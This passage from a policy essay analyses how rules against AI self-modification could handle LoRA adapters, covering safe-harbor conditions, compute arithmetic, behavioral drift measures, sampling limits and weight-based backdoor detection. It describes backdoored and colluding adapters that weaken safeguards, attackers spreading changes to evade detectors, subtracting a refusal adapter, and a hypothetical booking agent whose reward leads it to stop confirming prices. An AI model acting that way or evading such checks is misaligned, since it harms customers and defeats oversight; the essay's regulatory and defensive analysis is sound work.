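| Test | Alice's style | One employer's recruitment | Abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exceed a third of the original computation? | No | No | No |
| Does its purpose bring in stricter rules? | No | Yes, as a high-risk use | Yes, as a banned use |
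| Can the provider avoid a new assessment by planning the change? | No assessment needed | Yes, within documented limits | No |
| Is the file itself forbidden under the British definition? | No | No | Yes |

The compute test classifies all three the same way, although they differ greatly in the harm they could do. It is easy to apply and may be a fair way to decide who must write documentation, but a self-modification ban that used it would restrict almost no personal adapters.

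A test of purpose separates the three adapters well, but it depends on what people visibly do or say they intend. It would miss a misaligned adapter that someone had trained for an innocent purpose. The British definition has the same limit. It works for a file with one obvious use, but an inspector who found an unlabeled adapter would have to run it, or find out how it was trained, to know whether the definition applied.

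The planned-change test most closely addresses the concern behind a self-modification ban, which is that a system may change in ways nobody has reviewed. Under this test, a company could make a million adapters by an approved method without a new review, but would need one for a single adapter made differently. However, the test requires an approved starting point, and general-purpose assistants, for which companies are most likely to make personal adapters, usually don't have one.

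## What conditions could a safe harbor set?

A safe harbor in a self-modification ban would list conditions under which a company may make and use adapters without a new approval. The conditions could concern the adapter file, the computation behind it, the model's behavior or the company's procedures. Some of these rules come from published proposals or existing law, and others are hypothetical:

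| Rule | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1. Count every adapter as a modification | Hypothetical. MIRI's draft counts adapter training as a training run but leaves small runs free |
| 2. Exempt any adapter if the base file is unchanged | Hypothetical |
| 3. Exempt adapters up to a set rank or size | Hypothetical. Pacchiardi and colleagues list update size as a possible predictor of change but set no limit |
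| 4. Exempt adapters below a set amount of computation | Published for single runs, in MIRI's draft and the EU's one-third guideline. Hypothetical for totals |
| 5. Exempt adapters that pass a behavioral test | Published in part. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measures without thresholds |
| 6. Exempt adapters made by an approved process | Partly existing law, in the EU and FDA rules on changes planned in advance. The added conditions on logs, expiry, resets and pooling are hypothetical |

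### Four cases

Suppose a company trains a rank-8 adapter on Alice's emails so that a model can imitate her writing. It also trains a booking agent to operate a travel agency's software, using reinforcement learning with a reward for each completed booking. A third product rewrites its own adapter every night from the logs of that day's work, without an engineer. Finally, the company averages a million users' adapters and merges the result into its next base model.

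In the table, "restricted" means the company needs a new approval or may not proceed at all. The rank limit is 8, and the computing limit, taken from MIRI's draft, is 10²² FLOP per run.

| Rule | Alice's style | Booking agent | Nightly rewriting | Pooling into the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count every adapter | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| 2. Base file unchanged | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Restricted |
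| 3. Rank limit | Exempt | Exempt at rank 8 or below | Exempt each night | Restricted only if the limit covers the total change |
| 4. Computing limit | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Restricted only if earlier runs count |
| 5. Behavioral test | Exempt if it passes | Exempt if it passes tests of its actions | Needs a new test every night | Needs one thorough test of the new base |
| 6. Approved process | Exempt | Exempt if the plan covers its reward and tools | Exempt if each version starts from the approved base | Restricted |

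The first four rules treat Alice's style adapter the same as the one that a system rewrites every night, although nightly rewriting is much closer to what a self-modification ban is meant to stop. Rules 5 and 6 distinguish them, but require far more work from companies and inspectors.

### The case against a total ban

The simplest rule would count every adapter as self-modification, but that would include the adapters developers use to inspect and restrain models. Supporters of the rule could argue that users would lose little. A model with the user's history in its prompt often gives answers of similar quality, only more slowly.

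In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model, implanting a known behavior in each. They then trained a single LoRA adapter across all the copies to make them describe their own behavior. The adapter also worked on copies whose training had been very different, and it identified deliberately hidden behaviors better than earlier methods. A total ban would stop an inspector from attaching this adapter to a suspicious model.

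Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considered adapters as a safeguard when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It wanted to make the model less useful for building rival frontier models, for example in designing AI chips. The original system card, a safety document, listed the possible methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)". Willison (2026), a programmer, copied the passage on his blog before Anthropic removed it. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and users would not have known when they were active.

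Researchers objected strongly to the secrecy. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), dated June 11, describes a classifier that detects such requests. In the company's apps, an older model then answers them and the user gets a notice. The document still describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", but doesn't specify which of the methods that version used. Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures.

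The Fable 5 safeguard was meant to avoid speeding up AI development, which is also a main reason for banning self-modification. A total ban would have prohibited two of the three listed methods if it covered steering vectors. But Anthropic replaced the safeguard within two days with one that needs no adapter, so the episode doesn't show that adapters are necessary for this purpose. The episode is also a reason to require disclosure, because a company could use the same technique to make a product worse without telling customers.

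Introspection adapters are stronger evidence against a total ban. Legislators could exempt adapters for audits and safeguards, but they would have to specify how an operator may use them. An operator can multiply an adapter by a negative number and so subtract its effect. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, tried different strengths for a math adapter combined with three others. On a small set of math problems, the best setting subtracted half of the math adapter. An operator might also subtract an adapter meant to strengthen refusals, so an exemption should specify the adapter's strength and sign as well as its file.

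### Files, sizes and computation

An exemption for unchanged base files would restrict pooling only if the company merged the pooled adapter into the base weights. The company could stay exempt by keeping the adapter in a separate file and loading it for every user. Drafters could exclude the pooled adapter by limiting the exemption to adapters that serve one user or customer, but the nightly adapter would still be exempt.

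Rank limits have the problems described earlier, including that low-rank adapters sometimes misalign a model more than larger ones. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on size. In an experiment with 38 adapters, Paul trained some to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones. After the same number of training steps, the two kinds were the same size by his measures but differed in the shape and direction of their changes to the weights.

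A computing limit would rarely affect even a trained agent. Suppose the agency's model has 8 billion parameters and writes 32 answers of 1,000 tokens to each of 10,000 practice tasks. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token to write the answers and 4 to train on them, the total is

6 × 8,000,000,000 × 320,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about 1/650 of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft. If the adapter trains on 1 million tokens of logs each night, it would take about 850 years to reach the threshold, even under a rule that added up all the nights.

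It makes more sense for regulators to total the computation behind each finished model than everything a company does. The total for Alice's adapter would then include only its own training. The total for a base model that absorbed a million such adapters would be 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, above the reporting threshold, even though averaging and merging the finished adapters takes very little computation. Per-model totals would also protect privacy better than a company-wide total, because inspectors would need access to customers' data only if the company put that data to shared use.

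### Two measures of changed behavior

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to measure how far a modified model's behavior has moved from the original's. One compares capability profiles. A tester scores each model in four areas of ability, subtracts one model's scores from the other's and adds up the differences, ignoring their signs. Suppose the base model scores (3.0, 4.0, 2.5, 3.5) and the adapted model scores (3.2, 3.9, 2.5, 4.0). The distance is

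0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.8

They prefer this sum to the largest single difference, which is 0.5 in the example, partly because changes in the same direction add up. If one update raises an ability by 0.1 and the next raises it by another 0.1, the total distance is 0.2. Changes in opposite directions cancel out. The sum is useful for the nightly adapter if the company compares each version with the approved model. With a limit of 1, an adapter that moved 0.1 each night in the same direction would be over the limit after 11 nights, but it would pass every comparison with the previous night's version.

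The other measure compares answers to individual questions. Chance-adjusted probability agreement, or CAPA, comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). It is defined as

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A simple version uses only each model's chosen answer. Suppose the base and adapted models each get eight questions right on a ten-question test with four options per question. The base model misses questions 9 and 10, and the adapted model misses 8 and 9, choosing the same wrong option as the base on question 9. The models agree on eight questions, so the observed agreement is 0.8.

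Two unrelated models with the same accuracy would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions. They would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and a third of those times they would choose the same wrong option. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.653, and

CAPA = (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the ten questions are equally hard, the capability distance in this example is zero because both models got eight right, but CAPA reflects that they got different ones right.

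The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so even an exact copy of a model can score zero against the original. Suppose a model always gives the right option a probability of 0.7 and each of the three wrong ones 0.1. Its observed agreement with its copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, and its chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, which is also 0.52, so its CAPA is zero. An unmodified copy would therefore fail any test that required a positive score. A regulator would have to compare the adapted model's score against the base model with the base model's score against itself.

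Pacchiardi and colleagues think capability profiles suit general-purpose models better, because a model that has improved at a few specific tasks shouldn't count as new. CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions, but a tester can use this to look for changes in one subject. The researchers leave the thresholds for both measures to policymakers.

### Changes in disposition

A capability is something a model can do, while a disposition is something it tends to do. Suppose the agency's booking agent used to confirm the price with the customer 95 percent of the time. Confirming sometimes leads customers to cancel, and the reward counts only completed bookings, so after training the agent confirms the price only 40 percent of the time. Both versions would get full marks on a test in which the agent is told to confirm the price, so the capability distance between them would be zero even though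 customers were less protected.

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that a system's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave it for future work. CAPA could miss the same change, because an agent can choose the right option in a test about booking rules and still break those rules on the job. A test of disposition would have to put the agent in ordinary situations, without reminding it of the rules, and count how often it follows them.

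Such a test also has to measure the right disposition. On a set of 330 harmful requests, Paul found that adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6 percent on average, compared with 11.2 percent for his healthy adapters. Adapters trained to prefer unhelpful answers complied with only 15.3 percent. Their training had also changed the model, but a test of harmful requests doesn't measure helpfulness.

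Companies often use a second language model to grade the answers in such tests. The CAPA research found that a grading model gives higher scores to models whose answers are similar to its own. If a company grades Alice's adapted model with the base model it came from, the scores may be too high.

### How many adapters must a company test?

A company with a million adapters might test a random sample. If a share p of the adapters would fail, the chance that 300 randomly chosen ones all pass is

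(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1 percent, this is about 0.05, which gives the 95 percent limit of about 10,000 failures in a million mentioned earlier. A single failure in the sample would raise the limit to about 16,000. A tighter limit requires a much larger sample:

| Adapters tested, all passing | 95% upper limit on failures in a million |
|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 100 |
| 259,000 | 10 |

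These limits apply only to adapters that would fail the test, and some bad adapters may pass. If the test detects only half of the bad adapters, there could still be about 20,000 of them after 300 passes. The result also covers only the adapters that existed when the company drew the sample. If every adapter changes overnight, Monday's tests provide little evidence about Tuesday's adapters unless the company makes them all in the same way from similar data.

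Testing a random sample of adapters may be enough when the concern is an occasional poor style adapter, but it is a weak defense against someone who deliberately makes a dangerous one. A sample of 300 adapters out of a million has a 0.03 percent chance of including it.

A short test of every adapter would take fairly little computation. With an 8-billion-parameter model, answering 330 prompts at 500 tokens each takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, excluding grading. That is a twelfth of the computation needed to train an adapter on 1 million tokens, or about four-fifths of that needed to train one on 100,000 tokens. A test of that length would detect a jump from 11 to 27 percent, as in Paul's experiment, but could easily miss a rise of one or two percentage points.

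If a hypernetwork makes a new adapter for each question, testing every adapter would take far more computation than making it. So the company would have to test the hypernetwork itself on a wide range of user histories, including unusual and malicious ones.

### Combined adapters and new base models

Testing adapters separately may not show what they do together. Aharon and colleagues merged four public adapters, for math, code, general language and medicine, into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had already checked that each was made for this base model and had more than a negligible effect. After the merge, the model's score on grade-school math problems fell from 70.7 to 60.3 percent, and its score on a programming test fell from 62.8 to 44.5.

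Some of this loss may come from the individual adapters, because several lowered a score when used alone. But the strength at which they were combined clearly mattered too, since halving every adapter before adding it brought the math score back up to 70.5 percent and the programming score to 56.1.

Safety can fail in the same way. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports that adapters harmless by themselves can weaken a model's safeguards in a particular combination. Testing each file separately would miss this, and testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Sui and colleagues' LINEUP system mixes four of its 32 shared modules for each question, which gives 35,960 possible sets before it chooses how much of each module to use. An approval should therefore cover the exact combination in use or, for a system like LINEUP, the whole procedure for choosing and mixing modules.

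A new base model also makes old test results unreliable. Aharon and colleagues found a public adapter that was listed as based on Llama 3.1 but had been trained on Llama 3. It loaded without trouble but changed the model's answers in meaningless ways. Including it in the merge raised the loss on math problems from about 9 to 22 points. In a random sample of 80 public adapters, only six passed both of their checks, and most of the failures were due to mismatched base models. A company that controls its own files should have fewer mismatches, but even a small version change needs a check.

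A safe harbor could tie each approval to the fingerprint of one base model and end it when the base changes. The company would then have to retest its adapters and probably retrain many of them. Tan and colleagues measured a training time of 20.44 seconds for one user, and at that rate retraining a million adapters would take 237 days on one machine. A company with many machines could do it in a few days, but the cost would give it a reason to delay base updates, including those that fix safety problems. For urgent fixes, regulators could allow a short transition during which users get the new base without their adapters.

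### Screening adapter files

Researchers have tried to identify bad adapters from their weights alone, without running the model. This would let a company check every adapter with little compute and run longer tests only on suspicious ones. *PEFTGuard* (2024), an early detector of this kind, looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Ordinary tests often miss backdoors because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

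*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers by calculating five statistics for the change to each of four attention matrices in one late layer. One statistic, for example, measures how much of the change lies along a single direction. For each of three model families, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier then sorted 50 new harmless and 50 new backdoored adapters without a mistake. The two statistics that measure the size of the change were the least informative.

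Even if a detector raises no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters, the 95 percent upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 6 percent. In a million harmless adapters, that could mean 58,000 false alarms. The same limit applies to the rate of missed backdoors. The experiment also used only two kinds of trigger, which appeared in both the training and test adapters, and it assumed that the attacker wasn't trying to evade the detector. An attacker who knew the method could try to spread the change over more directions.

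Results can also fail to carry over to adapters made in another way. Paul's classifier perfectly separated healthy adapters from those trained on reversed preferences. But it scored every adapter he built from steering vectors as healthier than any adapter trained on reversed preferences, even though the steering adapters left the model unable to write coherent text. A company that relied on this classifier would have to know how each adapter was made before it could trust the score.

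Other methods aim to learn more than whether an adapter is bad. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts what an adapter is for and how well it performs. It first converts the adapter to a standard form, because different pairs of matrices A and B can have the same product. For example, doubling A and halving B changes every number in the file but not the model's behavior. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the strongest directions in the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' weights and monitors them for unusual behavior.

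Screening helps decide which adapters to test first. It depends too heavily on known training methods and known attacks to be the only condition for an exemption, and a clean result doesn't show whether combinations of adapters are safe.

### Process conditions

Under Rule 6, the regulator would approve a company's plan for making adapters. The plan would specify the base model, permitted data, training method, tests and largest acceptable change in test results. For the booking agent, it would also list the reward and the software the agent may use. If the agency later wanted to reward revenue instead of completed bookings, it would need a new approval, even if the adapter's rank and computation stayed the same.

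The company would log the fingerprints of the base and adapter, the source of the data and the test results, and its server would load only adapters that appear in the log. Keeping the adapters themselves takes more space. A rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 6 megabytes, so a year of nightly versions for a million users would fill about 2.2 petabytes. A company could keep the last month of versions and only fingerprints of older ones, but an investigator couldn't test the deleted ones later. The logs would also need protection, since the adapters may contain private information.

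Expiry would limit how long an unnoticed problem lasts. After 90 days, for example, Alice's adapter would stop working unless the company made a new one from the approved base and her current records. A reset condition for the nightly product would be stricter, requiring each night's training to start from the approved base instead of the previous adapter.

Even after a reset, a new adapter still depends partly on the previous one, because the day's logs contain answers written with it. Those answers can pass on misalignment even if they look harmless. To avoid this, the company could train only on what users wrote and on outside results, such as whether a program ran correctly. If the product can't work without training on its own earlier answers, the dependence remains, and the company should compare each new version with the approved model on a fixed set of tests before using it.

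The condition against returning user adapters to the shared model should cover the adapters, their outputs and any other model trained on them, because adapters can influence the next base model even if they are never merged into it. The condition would also rule out Merge-then-Adapt, which puts parts of some users' adapters into the weights that serve another user.

This condition, if applied strictly, would be a problem for hypernetworks and LINEUP, because their shared parts come from many users' records. Banning them would push companies back to training separately for each user, which takes more computation and isn't clearly safer. A regulator could instead treat each new version of the shared part as a change to the base that needs its own approval and full tests. The company would update the shared part perhaps twice a year, so thorough testing would be practical, and the personal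 parts could keep changing between updates under the approved process.
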